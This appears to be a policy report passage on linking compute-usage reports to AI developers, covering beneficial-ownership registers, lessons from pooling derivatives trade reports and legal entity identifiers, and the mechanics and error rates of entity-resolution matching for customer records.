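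The EU's sixth anti-money-laundering directive should remove some of these obstacles. It presumes that journalists, academics and civil-society groups have a legitimate interest if their work is connected with fighting money laundering. Since November 10, 2026, registers have had 12 working days to answer an application, and they can extend this by another 12. Successful applicants get a three-year certificate, which other EU countries must accept as proof of the applicant's role.

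Mondaq's *AMLD6 And Beneficial Ownership Central Registers* reports that Ireland has already dropped the condition that led to the refusal. Progress elsewhere has been slower. *Two months on* (Abbott Pugh, 2026) reports that on September 25, 2026, the Commission sent formal notices to 18 countries, including France, Germany and the Netherlands, that had missed deadlines for the access rules or had not told it what they had done.

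#### Would an AI regulator have access?

The court's ruling didn't affect police forces and other authorities that investigate money laundering. The directive gives them immediate and free access to registers across the EU, without any warning to the company concerned. Tax authorities and officials who enforce sanctions have the same right.

An office that pooled compute reports isn't on that list. It also couldn't easily claim a legitimate interest, because the directive ties that to money laundering, terrorist financing and the crimes behind them, and training a large model without reporting it isn't one of those crimes. Banks and certain other businesses can consult the registers when they check customers, but renting out chips doesn't by itself make a company one of those businesses. A compute provider might get access as a prospective business partner, a category in the Irish rules,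 but only for purposes connected with money laundering.

Legislators could solve this by adding an AI regulator to the list. The privacy objection would be weaker than in the Luxembourg cases, since a few officials would look up a few large customers. Legislators would still have to show that the access was necessary and proportionate, which would be easier if the regulator could search only for companies named in a compute report.

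### Singapore, Malaysia and Hong Kong

Access is also restricted in the Asian jurisdictions that matter most for the documented compute deals. Singapore set up a central register of companies' controllers in 2020 and opened it to public agencies but not to the general public. Malaysia added beneficial-ownership reporting to its company law in 2024, with a 20% threshold for shareholders, and also kept the register closed to ordinary searches. Since 2018, Hong Kong has required each company to keep its own list of controllers and show it to law enforcement officers on request, so there is no central file to search.

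For a pool, the main consequence would be delay. An official in Norway who received a report about Spring could not look up its controllers in Singapore's register and would need help from an agency there. Malaysia's lower threshold is an advantage because it would include each of the five owners with 20%. But the same five could own a Singapore company without appearing in the register there, unless one of them had another form of control.

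These arrangements broadly match the international standard, Recommendation 24 of the Financial Action Task Force, under which countries should make sure that their authorities can quickly obtain adequate, accurate and up-to-date information on companies' beneficial owners. Since its revision in March 2022, the recommendation has called for a register or an equally efficient mechanism. It doesn't require public access.

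Most countries did badly even against the older version. The task force's April 2022 review of its country evaluations found that 52% of countries had adequate laws and structures for identifying the owners of companies, but only 9% were achieving good results in practice. Those figures are several years old, and countries have changed their laws since. Still, the gap is a warning that a register required by law may not work well. The task force is due to evaluate the UK again in 2027, and Spotlight on Corruption expects the reliability of Companies House to be a central issue.

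### The US exemption

The United States exempted most companies from reporting their owners soon after it began collecting the information. The Corporate Transparency Act had required companies to report their beneficial owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. In March 2025, FinCEN issued an interim rule exempting companies formed in the United States. It made the exemption permanent in August 2026 (U.S. Treasury, *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*, 2026) and said it would delete the information US persons had already submitted.

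The exemption depends on where a company was formed, not on who owns it. Aivres is a California company, so it would be exempt despite its Chinese parent. Any other foreign developer could stay out of the database by renting computing through a subsidiary formed in an American state.

Few companies still have to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* explains that the requirement now covers only certain companies formed abroad and registered to do business in a US state or tribal jurisdiction. Even these companies don't have to name owners who are US persons. A Singapore company that rented American chips over the internet without registering in any state would not have to report.

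Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the old requirement a burden on "millions of law-abiding business owners". That is a reasonable complaint about a law that covered small family firms, but it hardly applies to compute reporting, which would affect very few customers. If the government collected owners' names through cloud providers, as the 2024 draft rule proposed, officials would now have almost nothing in FinCEN's database to compare them with.

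The law firm Butler Snow suggests in *FinCEN Finalizes Changes to the Corporate Transparency Act* that the exemption for domestic companies may not be permanent. FinCEN changed its own rules and left the Act in place, so a future administration could try to restore the requirement, but it would have to collect the deleted information again.

### When the parent is in another country

A national register usually covers companies formed in that country, which is a problem when a company's parent is foreign. The subsidiary is supposed to report the people at the top of the ownership chain, but it may know only what its parent chooses to tell it. The registrar can demand an explanation from the subsidiary but has little power over the foreign parent.

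Under UK rules, whether the register names a subsidiary's parent can depend on the parent's legal position. A British subsidiary can name a company as its controller if that company is also on the UK register or has shares listed on certain stock exchanges. If Tarn Research were British and Tarn AI were listed in New York, the register could name Tarn AI, which is what a compute analyst would need. If Tarn AI were instead an unlisted foreign company with many small investors, Tarn Research would have to look beyond it for a controlling person, find nobody, and report that it had no registrable controller, even though Tarn AI's control would be the same.

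From July 2027, the EU will require some companies formed elsewhere to register their owners in an EU country. The duty can be triggered by buying real estate there, winning a public contract, or doing business with a bank, accountant or other firm that has to carry out money-laundering checks. The last trigger applies only to higher-risk categories of foreign companies and sectors, according to GGI Global Alliance's *EU Anti-Money Laundering Regulation* (2026). Renting computing isn't a trigger, so a developer's foreign subsidiary could rent chips from a data center in Finland without ever entering an EU register, though it would have to register if it bought the building.

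The EU is also trying to make its national registers work together. Authorized users can search them through a central platform, and Open Ownership's *European Union takes important steps towards standardised and interoperable beneficial ownership information* explains that companies will have to file in a uniform format. Shared fields should help software compare a Finnish entry with a French one, but Boffa (2026) reports in *Firms may see leniency on discrepancy reports* that the new format will not apply to older entries immediately.

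Discrepancy checks may improve accuracy more than the format does. Under the new EU rules, if a bank concludes that the register is wrong about a customer's owners, it must ask the customer to submit a correction within 14 days. The bank has usually seen documents that the registrar hasn't, and it can close the account of a customer who won't cooperate. Compute providers that investigate their customers, as Nscale did with Spring, could contribute similar information, but the law doesn't currently require them to.

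### Two shell companies with the same owner

Ownership registers can add the most to LEI data when one person directly owns several companies. Suppose Lena Tarn owns Alder Ltd in country A and Birch Ltd in country B directly, rather than through Tarn AI. Each company rents enough computing for 6 × 10^25 operations. They have different names, addresses and LEIs, and both correctly report that a natural person controls them, so their LEI records show no common parent. If both countries require ownership filings and she files honestly, her name will appear in both registers. An analyst could then link the companies and add up their computing, which comes to 1.2 × 10^26 operations and is above the threshold.

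Finding Lena Tarn listed as the owner of both companies would justify an inquiry but would not prove that they had trained one model. One might be a drug-discovery firm and the other a video-game studio. The analyst would also have to establish that both entries referred to the same person. EU rules give users with a legitimate interest only the month and year of an owner's birth, though authorities can see the full date.

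Timing should be less of a problem. A large run can take months, and a new EU company must report its owners "without undue delay". Even if Tarn closed both companies as soon as the run finished, the EU rules would keep their ownership information available for at least five years.

It is difficult to know how often dishonest owners would file truthfully. A World Bank study cited by Transparency International EU found that 70% of grand corruption cases involved anonymously owned companies. That shows how useful such companies are to people with something to hide, but not how many of those people a register would expose.

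Luxembourg's experience hints that ownership registers can change behavior. In 2020, the year after it opened its public register, more companies deregistered in the country than registered, for the first time in its history. Transparency International EU treats this as a sign of how secretive Luxembourg's financial system had been. Some owners probably closed companies to avoid disclosure, but 2020 was also the first year of the pandemic, and owners who wanted secrecy could have moved their companies to another country. A developer that rents computing over the internet could move its shell company just as easily, since the chips don't have to be in the country where the company is registered.

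## What did financial regulators learn from pooling national trade reports?

Financial regulators have already tried to combine national reports that name different companies. After 2008, regulators in many countries began to collect records of derivatives trades. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or whether a company repays its debts. Regulators worried most about over-the-counter (OTC) derivatives, which two firms arrange directly instead of through an exchange, so outsiders may not know they exist.

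This secrecy became a problem when the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in September 2008. Lehman had traded through subsidiaries in several countries, and supervisors urgently needed to know which firms stood to lose money. No shared code identified the Lehman companies, so a bank had to search its own records for each one under whatever names its staff had entered.

Even with a complete list, the bank couldn't just add up what it was owed, because derivatives contracts often let two companies set off gains against losses. If one Lehman subsidiary owed the bank $50 million on one contract and the bank owed the same subsidiary $40 million on another, the bank might have only $10 million at risk. If the contracts were with different subsidiaries, it might have the full $50 million at risk. The bank therefore had to know both which legal entity had signed each contract and which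 group that entity belonged to.

In 2009 the leaders of the G20, a group of major economies, agreed that firms should report all OTC derivatives to databases called trade repositories. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, then studied how to combine the data. FSB (2014) counted 25 repositories in 11 jurisdictions, including some that had been announced but weren't yet running.

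### Why nobody could add up the national reports

The consultation draft of the FSB's *Feasibility study on approaches to aggregate OTC derivatives data* (2014) describes how differently countries had carried out the same G20 decision. Some required both parties to report a trade, and others only one. Reporting deadlines ranged from the day of the trade to weeks later. Only some countries collected the market value of a contract or the collateral behind it. Repositories also disagreed on whether the "quantity" of a trade meant the number of contracts or their value.

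The law was a separate obstacle. In Brazil, India, Russia and Turkey, repositories could send their data only to national authorities. Elsewhere, foreign regulators often needed an international agreement before they could see any data, and an analyst might not know which repository held the relevant records. The OTC Space's *Over-the-Counter (OTC) Derivative Primer 5* concludes that repositories would be of limited use for studying financial stability until countries removed these barriers. Common identifiers wouldn't have helped an analyst who had no right to the data, and the same would be true of pooled compute reports.

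The draft study compares three ways to pool the data: repositories could copy their records into one central database, they could keep the records and let a central index find and combine them on request, or each regulator could collect raw data from the repositories and combine it itself. Only the third method was available at the time. In the final version of the study, the FSB strongly preferred either of the first two. It also called three identifiers critical whichever method regulators chose: the LEI for companies, a unique transaction identifier (UTI) for individual trades and a unique product identifier (UPI) for types of contract.

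According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Feasibility study on approaches to aggregate OTC derivatives data* (2014), a summary of the final study, work on a global mechanism for pooling trade reports was not supposed to wait until the identifiers were finished. Even so, no worldwide pool of trade reports is known to exist. The benefits described below come from national and European data, so they are evidence that identifiers help regulators link records they can already see.

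### One trade, two reports

Company codes alone can't prevent double counting. Suppose a French bank and an American bank agree on a $100 million derivative. The French bank reports it to a repository in Europe and the American bank to one in the United States. Adding the two databases together would count this as $200 million of trades. Both reports contain the correct LEIs for both banks, but so would reports on two separate $100 million trades between them, so the LEIs can't show whether there was one trade or two.

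If both banks report a trade under the same unique transaction identifier (UTI), an analyst can delete the duplicate. Under international guidance, a UTI includes the legal entity identifier (LEI) of the party that generates it, so two firms can both number a trade "1001" without creating the same UTI. The unique product identifier (UPI) lets the analyst add up contracts of the same kind without mixing in others.

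Without a shared UTI, the analyst can look for reports with the same parties, terms, date and time, and accept some errors. But the FSB found two situations in which even this is impossible:

- The repositories have removed all information about the parties. They would have to remove the UTI too, since it contains a company's code.
- The repositories have already added the trades into totals, so the analyst can't see which trades each total includes.

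A partial solution is to replace each company's name with the same invented code in every database, so that analysts can add up a company's trades without knowing who it is. This works only if the repositories coordinate, because analysts can't match the records if one repository calls a company "1234" and another calls it "ABCD". Governments that wanted to keep compute customers confidential would likewise have to coordinate their codes or lose the ability to match records. If a country shared only its national total, analysts couldn't remove duplicates.

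#### The same error in compute reports

Suppose Osier Cloud, the invented reseller from earlier sections, rents computing from a provider called Harrow Data and sells all of it to Tarn AI. Harrow and Osier each file a correct report in its own country.

| Reported by | Customer named | Operations reported |
|---|---|---|
| Harrow Data, the provider | Osier Cloud | 6 × 10^25 |
| Osier Cloud, the reseller | Tarn AI | 6 × 10^25 |
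| **Total in the pool** | | **1.2 × 10^26** |

The chips performed only 6 × 10^25 operations, but the pool shows twice as many, which is above the 10^26 threshold. Correct LEIs for all three companies wouldn't change the total. An analyst could ignore every report that named a reseller as the customer, which would give the correct total here. But if Osier failed to file its report, the same rule would remove all 6 × 10^25 operations from the pool.

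Resale reports are also harder to match than reports of an ordinary derivatives trade. In a derivatives trade, the two banks report the same contract, so their reports should contain the same parties and terms. Harrow and Osier report different contracts, probably with different prices and dates, and only Osier is a party to both.

Finance has a closer equivalent in central clearing. In a cleared trade, the clearing house becomes the buyer to the seller and the seller to the buyer, so one contract becomes two. The FSB found that some jurisdictions treated this as a change to the original trade, while others wanted firms to report that the trade had ended and new ones had begun. Combining reports that used different methods could easily lead to miscounts. For compute, this suggests that a shared number should follow the computing through each resale instead of identifying a single contract.

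### What happened when codes became compulsory

Regulators had much more success with the LEI in derivatives than in the economy as a whole. The FSB's *Thematic Review on Implementation of the Legal Entity Identifier* (2019) found that 49 of its members' 101 published rules on the LEI required at least some firms to have one. Most of the other rules asked for a code only if the firm already had one, or made it optional.

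| Group, 2018–19 | Share with an LEI |
|---|---|
| Firms reporting new derivatives trades, by value, in 16 jurisdictions | 96–100% |
| The other parties to those trades in the US, UK and euro area, by value | 99–100% |
| The other parties in Japan, by value | 94% |
| The other parties in Japan, by number of trades | 63% |
| All eligible companies in Canada, the EU and the US | 2–7% |

Japan had asked for LEIs without obliging firms to get one, which may explain why many smaller trades there lacked a code. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of making LEIs mandatory. Australia didn't strictly require them either, and its figure for the other parties was 87% by both number and value. Its rules accepted two other international codes, and in practice firms that had neither would get an LEI. Foreign rules also pushed firms to get a code, since a company might need one to trade with a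 bank in Europe.

The timing also suggests that making the codes mandatory works. The FSB found that the number of codes rose markedly when the EU introduced derivatives reporting in 2014, when it revised those rules in 2017 and when it extended the requirement to other financial trades in January 2018. Companies might have obtained some of these codes anyway, but it is hard to think of another reason so many would apply at those times.

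#### "No LEI, no trade"

The 2018 rules, known as MiFID II and MiFIR, became known for the slogan "no LEI, no trade". McCann FitzGerald's *LEI Requirements under MiFID II Delayed* explains that an investment firm had to obtain a corporate client's LEI before providing any service that would require a report to the regulator. This applied even if the client's own country had no LEI rule. According to ICMA, a bond market trade association, regulators originally planned for their software to reject a report if the LEI was missing or had been issued after the trade.

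On December 20, 2017, two weeks before the start date, the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, relaxed the rule for six months because some firms would not get LEIs from all their clients in time. Clients still needed an LEI, but firms could serve them before they had one if the firms first obtained the documents needed to apply on their behalf. National regulators changed their software to accept LEIs issued after the trade, as Regulation Tomorrow's *MiFID II temporary period for LEIs to end in July 2018* (2018) explains.

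The relaxation ended on schedule, after ESMA had seen a "significant increase" in the number of clients and issuers with LEIs. For trades after July 2, 2018, the software again checked that the client's LEI had been issued on or before the trade date, according to *Esma publishes new information regarding the LEI requirements under MiFIR* (2018), a notice from Sweden's financial regulator, Finansinspektionen.

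A similar rule for compute providers would probably need a shorter grace period. A large training run takes weeks or months, so a customer that signed a contract without an LEI could easily get one before the provider had to report the run. But a new shell company could get an LEI just as easily, and that LEI would pass the European check.

#### Codes for companies that don't want them

The European rules also applied to companies that issued shares or bonds, which caused an unexpected problem. At a meeting with the FSB, market participants pointed out that any broker could list a security on a German stock exchange without the issuer's consent. A company in Asia might therefore need an LEI because a broker it didn't know had listed its shares in Germany, and the exchange might have no contract with the company that it could use to demand one. Harrow Data would be in a similar position if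 it had to supply an LEI for Tarn AI, because its only contract is with Osier.

Renewal also depends on the rules. The EU's roughly 350,000 parties to derivatives contracts had to keep their LEIs current, and fewer than 1% of the codes in reports had lapsed. Investment firms had to collect their other clients' codes but did not have to make sure the clients renewed them. In the UK, then still in the EU, companies renewed only 52% of the codes due for renewal.

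India went further than most countries. Its central bank made banks require LEIs from companies that had borrowed above a set amount, and companies that missed the deadline could lose access to credit. In January 2019, India had the highest LEI renewal rate of any FSB member, at 93%. A compute rule could use the same design, with a threshold that exempts small customers and a serious penalty for large ones that don't comply.

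China's experience shows that making codes cheap isn't enough to get companies to obtain and renew them. Chinese companies could get an LEI for free in 2019, but the country had only 1,668 codes and a renewal rate of 57%. It has many more codes now, though nearly all have lapsed.

### What regulators could do with the codes

Before the LEI, Italy's central credit register, which records bank loans, identified foreign borrowers only by name and country. If two banks reported loans to the same company under "ABC S.A." and "ABC Société anonyme", the register would count two borrowers and underestimate how much the company owed. It also sometimes merged two companies with similar names. Italian officials told the FSB that using LEIs as a common code had reduced both kinds of error.

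The Netherlands used LEIs to join separate reports on the same transaction and identify every firm in the chain. A compute analyst would want to do something similar with Harrow, Osier and Tarn AI. The Bank of Russia used LEIs to map the foreign subsidiaries of Russian groups after finding company names unreliable.

In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority said LEIs made it easier to catch market abuse, including by traders who placed orders with several brokers. An AI developer could similarly split a training run among several compute providers. LEIs would reveal the split only if the developer bought from each provider through the same company.

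When the FSB surveyed its members, 14 respondents said the LEI was improving financial reporting or analysis and two said it wasn't. The rest didn't answer fully or thought it was too early to tell. Most of these authorities had chosen to adopt the system, and their opinions don't measure how many errors it prevented.

### What the codes did not fix

Identifiers could show that two reports concerned the same bank, but they didn't make the reports comparable. If one country collected the market value of trades and another didn't, an analyst still couldn't calculate the bank's total exposure. Compute reports would have the same problem if one country recorded the number of operations and another recorded only the speed of the chips.

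The EU's securities regulator also found that some firms entered the LEI of a foreign branch where they should have entered the head office's. A branch is part of the same legal entity as its head office, so an analyst who didn't know how the two codes were connected could count one company as two.

The UTI works only if both parties to a trade use the same one. If the French and American banks each generate a UTI for their trade, the pool will again show two trades. When both sides must report, a mismatch can help the regulator notice that something is wrong, but if only one side reports, the regulator has no second report to compare.

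The data was weakest on parent companies. In early 2019, only 6.2% of LEI records from FSB members named an ultimate parent, and worldwide, 56% of ultimate parents had no LEI that their subsidiaries could report. The number of LEIs has since more than doubled, but in July 2026 only about 4% of records named any parent. The 6.2% and 4% figures don't cover quite the same records, but they suggest that issuing more LEIs did little to show how companies are related.

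The reasons companies gave for not naming a parent also look suspicious. In Spain, 84% of all LEI holders said that their parent didn't have to consolidate their accounts. In Germany, only 8% gave that reason, while 64% said that no known person controlled them, as did 81% in Japan. Corporate ownership probably doesn't differ this much between countries. Local issuers or agents may have steered applicants toward a standard answer. If so, the answers are weak evidence of who owns the companies.

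In 22% of US records in 2019, companies gave a lack of consent or another obstacle as their reason for not naming their ultimate parent. The US derivatives regulator told the FSB that such opt-outs were the biggest barrier to better parent data.

### How far the comparison with compute goes

A compute pool would be much smaller, because hundreds of thousands of firms trade derivatives but few customers can pay for tens of thousands of advanced chips. Small firms complained about the price of an LEI, which in 2019 was usually $65 or less for the first year and $50 or less for each renewal. That price would be negligible for anyone renting computing on this scale.

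Large companies are also more likely to have a code already. In preliminary data from nine EU countries, only 7% of corporate borrowers had an LEI, but they accounted for 48% of the money owed. This is only partly reassuring, because codes are much rarer among subsidiaries than among parent companies. In 2018, the world's most important banks all had an LEI for their parent company, but many of their subsidiaries had none. An AI developer might well rent computing through a subsidiary, which may not have a code.

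High coverage is also less useful for finding a split training run than for measuring market risk. A regulator can learn a lot about the risk in Japan's derivatives market from 94% of the trades by value. But an official with records of 94% of the computing may find no trace of a split run, because a developer trying to hide one would take care to use the other 6%.

Most derivatives traders have little reason to avoid being linked to their own group, and they want their contracts to be clear enough to enforce. But a compute customer that cannot legally buy advanced chips, or that wants to keep a training run below a reporting threshold, could lose the whole project if its parent were recorded accurately. A compulsory LEI would make such a company identify itself, but it could use a new subsidiary and withhold the parent's name.

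Europe's strongest advantage was that firms elsewhere wanted to trade there. In *DTCC comments responding to ESMA statement on LEI grace period*, carried by Mondo Visione, Larry Thompson of DTCC, a company that runs trade repositories, warned that firms outside Europe without an LEI "simply will not be able to trade with European counterparties". No compute regulator has that much leverage over customers everywhere. If Norway barred Tarn AI from renting chips without an LEI, Tarn AI could look for a data center in a country that didn't require one. US chip export controls might eliminate some of those alternatives.

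## How are customer records matched when they share no identifier?

If some countries in a pool didn't collect LEIs or company numbers, analysts would have to link those countries' reports by comparing names, addresses and other details. This kind of entity resolution looks only for records of the same company, so it wouldn't link Tarn Research to its parent, Tarn AI.

### Five records of two companies

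Suppose a pool contains the five invented records below. Tarn Research has changed its name to Marram Systems and now uses the address of a formation agent, a firm that sets up companies and often lets them use its address. Qinghe Computing is unrelated to Tarn but uses the same agent.

| Record | Name | Address | Country | Telephone | Actual company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tarn Research Ltd | 14 Mill Lane | A | 555 0142 | Tarn Research |
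| 2 | TARN RESEARCH LIMITED | 14 Mill Ln. | B | 555-0142 | Tarn Research |
| 3 | Marram Systems Ltd | Suite 300, 8 Quay Road | C | 555 0142 | Tarn Research, under its new name |
| 4 | Qinghe Computing Ltd | Suite 300, 8 Quay Road | C | 555 0188 | Qinghe Computing |
| 5 | Ching Ho Computing Co. | 22 Canal Street | D | 555 0188 | Qinghe Computing |

The countries differ because some providers entered the place where the customer is registered and others the place where it uses the chips.

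#### Cleaning

The software first puts every record into a standard form. It converts capitals to lowercase, removes punctuation, expands abbreviations such as "Ln." and moves legal forms such as "Ltd" into a separate field. Records 1 and 2 now have the same name and address.

The legal form in a company's name needs care in matching because two companies may have names that differ only in legal form, and a company can change its legal form and remain the same company. *Beyond Traditional Algorithms* (Azqueta-Gavaldon and Ramos Cosgrove, 2025) describes how Spain's central bank identifies foreign companies, and lists changed legal forms among the difficulties, along with outdated names and letters that Spanish doesn't use.

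Cleaning doesn't help with records 4 and 5. The company's Chinese name is 清河, "clear river". In pinyin, mainland China's standard spelling system, this becomes "Qinghe", but a Hong Kong office might write "Ching Ho", and another provider might translate the name. The Levenshtein distance, a common measure of similarity, counts the single-letter changes needed to turn one word into another. Turning "qinghe" into "chingho" takes three changes, but turning it into "qinghai", a different name, takes only two. Different names can also have the same pinyin spelling, as 青河 also becomes "Qinghe". A field for the name in Chinese characters would avoid both problems.

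#### Choosing candidate pairs

Comparing every pair of records soon becomes unmanageable as the number of records grows, because *n* records make *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Five records make ten pairs, but the 174,000 company records on which De Meer Pardo and Braschler (2025) tested matching methods in *TransClean* make about 15 billion.

Most programs therefore compare only pairs that have something in common, a step called blocking. If a program picks pairs that share an address, a telephone number or a distinctive word in the name, it will pick 1–2, 1–3, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–5. All but 3–4 are true matches. If it picked pairs by name alone, it would pick only 1–2, and no later step could recover the other three matches.

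Blocking can work very well when records of the same company resemble each other. The better of two methods in De Meer Pardo and Braschler's test reduced 15 billion pairs of records to 430,000 and kept 98% of the true matches. However, a program generated those records, so real ones might be harder to match.

### Scoring a pair

The software then compares the fields of each candidate pair and combines the results into a score. The classic method is the Fellegi-Sunter model, named after the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter, who published it in 1969. Splink's *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to free matching software from the UK's Ministry of Justice, explains the two probabilities that the model needs for each field:

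- *m* is the probability that the field agrees if both records describe the same company.
- *u* is the probability that the field agrees if they describe different companies.

If the field agrees, the software adds log2(*m*/*u*) to the score. If it disagrees, the software adds log2((1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*)), which is normally negative. Each extra point doubles the odds that the records match.

Records 1 and 2 agree on name and address but disagree on country. The values of *m* and *u* here are invented, whereas a real system would estimate them from data.

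| Evidence | *m* | *u* | Ratio | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name agrees | 0.95 | 0.0001 | 0.95/0.0001 = 9,500 | +13.2 |
| Address agrees | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.9/0.01 = 90 | +6.5 |
| Country disagrees | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 | −1.0 |
| **Combined** | | | **427,500** | **+18.7** |

The evidence makes a match 427,500 times more likely than it was before the comparison. But a random pair of customers is very unlikely to match. If the odds were one to a million at the start, they are now 427,500 to a million, or 0.4275. To turn odds into a probability, the software divides them by one plus the odds:

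0.4275 / 1.4275 ≈ 0.30

The probability of a match is therefore only about 30%, even though the names and addresses are identical. A matching telephone number raises it to 99.97% if *m* is 0.8 and *u* is 0.0001 for telephone numbers, because agreement then multiplies the odds by another 8,000.

Agreement on a field is stronger evidence of a match when the field has many possible values. *Deduplicating and linking large datasets using Splink* (Real World Data Science, 2023) gives the example of records of people, where a shared postcode counts for more than a shared surname because unrelated people are less likely to share a postcode by chance. Likewise, a shared address is stronger evidence when fewer customers use it. If one customer in ten uses the formation agent's address, sharing it multiplies the odds of a match by only 0.9/0.1, or 9. Sharing an address that one customer in 10,000 uses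 would multiply them by 9,000. A good system would therefore give less weight to addresses known to belong to agents.

#### The other four pairs

The table shows results for all five pairs, calculated with the general values of *m* and *u* given above. For the last column, the software also has each company's former names and its name in Chinese characters.

| Pair | Same company? | Fields that agree | Match probability | With former and Chinese names |
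|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Yes | Name, address, telephone | 99.97% | 99.97% |
| 1–3 | Yes | Telephone | 0.002% | 79% |
| 2–3 | Yes | Telephone | 0.002% | 79% |
| 3–4 | No | Address, country | 0.0003% | 0.0003% |
| 4–5 | Yes | Telephone | 0.002% | 79% |

Without the extra names, the software finds only one of the four true matches. A reused telephone number doesn't outweigh a different name, address and country. The extra names are often available, and Azqueta-Gavaldon and Ramos Cosgrove propose collecting official and previous names automatically from national company registers.

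Matching also needs a rule for uncertain pairs, such as two records with a 79% probability of belonging to the same customer. The Ministry of Justice's *Splink Master Record* describes a system that matches people's records across prisons, probation and courts. The system treats any pair above a set threshold as the same person and gives that person a new shared identifier. IWeb's *Probabilistic Rules/Logic*, a guide on an Arizona health department website, describes a system with a third result, "unsure". That third option would suit a compute pool, since an official could phone the customer to check.

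#### When one fact counts several times

The model multiplies the ratios for different fields, which is correct only if the fields are independent both among pairs that truly match and among pairs that don't. Within each group, agreement on one field must not make agreement on another more likely.

Formation agents break this assumption. Suppose records 3 and 4 also listed the agent's telephone number and email address next to the companies' own, and the software used the same *m* and *u* for email as for telephone numbers. The names disagree, which multiplies the odds by 0.05, but everything else agrees:

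0.05 × 90 × 3 × 8,000 × 8,000 = 864 million

The software would calculate a 99.9% probability that these two unrelated companies match. It would count the shared address, telephone number and email address as separate evidence, even though the companies share all three only because they hired the same agent. Accountants and law firms that fill in forms for several clients could cause the same error.

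### From pairs to groups

The last step, clustering, turns matching pairs into groups. In the simplest method, all records connected by a chain of matches go into one group. If record 1 matches record 2 and record 2 matches record 3, the software puts all three together.

This can recover matches that the software missed, but it also spreads mistakes. With the former and Chinese names, the software correctly forms two groups, 1–2–3 and 4–5. If it then makes the agent error and links records 3 and 4, it treats all five records as one company. That one false link creates six false pairs, because each of the three Tarn records is now grouped with both Qinghe records. With two groups of 50 records, one false link would create 2,500 false pairs.

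#### Measuring the errors

The two basic measures are precision and recall:

- Precision is the share of the links the software made that are correct.
- Recall is the share of the true links that the software found.

Researchers often combine precision and recall into an F1 score, which is twice their product divided by their sum. F1 is high only if both are high.

Researchers can also calculate precision and recall for groups, one record at a time. A record's precision is the share of records in its group that actually belong to its company, counting the record itself. Its recall is the share of its company's records that are in the group. The averages over all records are called B-cubed precision and recall. A stricter measure counts how many companies the software recovered exactly, with no records missing or added.

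| Data the software had | Pair precision | Pair recall | B-cubed precision | B-cubed recall | Companies recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original fields | 100% | 25% | 100% | 53% | 0 of 2 |
| Former and Chinese names as well | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2 of 2 |
| The agent's contact details as well | 40% | 100% | 52% | 100% | 0 of 2 |

Someone who checked only recall would think the third result was perfect.

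#### Checking links before merging groups

Records with little information are especially likely to join unrelated groups. *Entity Resolution in Practice* (Pavani, Aluri and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a team at Walmart, gives the example of a restaurant record that contains only the name "Sakura Sushi". This record matches restaurants of that name in Portland and Seattle because it has no address or telephone number to conflict with either. The software then joins the two restaurants without comparing them with each other.

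The team solves this by comparing up to three typical records from each group before merging the groups, and keeping them apart if any comparison fails. In the example above, the software would compare record 1 with records 4 and 5, find almost nothing in common and leave the groups separate. But this rule could also keep a renamed company apart from its old records if nobody had supplied the former name.

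Pavani and colleagues tested this on six public datasets, none of them from company registers. On the largest, with five million records, simple chaining reduced the F1 score for pairs from 0.667 to 0.002, and the extra check restored it fully. On a set of music records, chaining reduced F1 from 0.540 to zero, and the check recovered only about half of the loss because the underlying comparisons were too unreliable for it to correct.

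De Meer Pardo and Braschler found a similarly sharp drop in precision with company records. Of the pairs that one language model, DistilBERT, labelled as matches, 86% were correct, but precision fell to 0.02% when they included all the pairs implied by chaining. The precision of a stronger method, CLER, fell only from 98% to 87%.

They then looked for groups in which the model's decisions were inconsistent, such as matching record 1 to 2 and 2 to 3 but not 1 to 3. Their program split these groups at the weakest links. To simulate human review, it also used the correct answers for up to 10,000 selected pairs. This raised the stronger method's precision to 98.5%, while its recall stayed at about 87%. In a small pool, officials could check every doubtful link, which would be more reliable than cutting some automatically.

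### Why false links multiply in a large pool

A program can be right about almost every pair and still produce mostly false links. Suppose a pool has 10,000 customer records, with 200 true links between them. The number of pairs is

10,000 × 9,999 / 2 = 49,995,000

If the program wrongly matches one in every 100,000 unrelated pairs, it will make about 500 false links. If it also finds 180 of the 200 true links, its recall is 90%, but its precision is

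180 / (180 + 500) ≈ 26%

Nearly three out of four of the program's links are false, even though it classifies 99.999% of all pairs correctly. To reach 90% precision, it could make only 20 false links, or one for every 2.5 million unrelated pairs.

Records are much easier to match accurately in smaller pools. With 1,000 records there are about 500,000 pairs, and the same error rate gives five false links. If there are 20 true links and the program finds 18, then 18 of its 23 links are correct, a precision of 78%. With 100 records, it would probably make no false links. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of records, while the number of true links may grow only in proportion to it. Lowering the reporting threshold to catch split training runs would therefore give the program more true links to find, but a smaller share of the links it reports would be correct.

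Blocking reduces the number of comparisons, but the error rate among the remaining pairs is higher because they look alike. Gupta measured this with a method that compares three-letter sequences in company names. The method wrongly matched almost none of the unrelated pairs chosen at random, but 4.6% of the unrelated pairs that shared a distinctive word. At that rate, 10,000 such pairs would produce 460 false links.

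### How well do current methods work on company records?

Results from recent tests look impressive at first, but the tests differ from a compute pool in important ways.

#### Spain's central bank

Azqueta-Gavaldon and Ramos Cosgrove used 65 Portuguese cases from one day's work at the central bank. In each case, a program compared the name a bank had reported with the name in an official source, then accepted or rejected the match. Their percentages are consistent with 63 scored cases, of which 58 should have been accepted and five rejected.

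| Method | Accuracy | Wrongly accepted, out of five |
|---|---|---|
| Levenshtein distance | 92.1% | 2 |
| Cosine similarity, which compares the pieces of text in two names | 93.7% | 1 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 93.7% | 4 |
| Alibaba's Qwen2.5 | 95.2% | 2 |
| Accepting every name (calculated) | 92.1% | 5 |

Qwen2.5 had the highest accuracy, but a program that accepted every case would have done almost as well. According to the paper's summary, the language models had fewer false positives than the older methods, but this contradicts the paper's figures. The test included only five cases that should be rejected, too few to show which method is safest.

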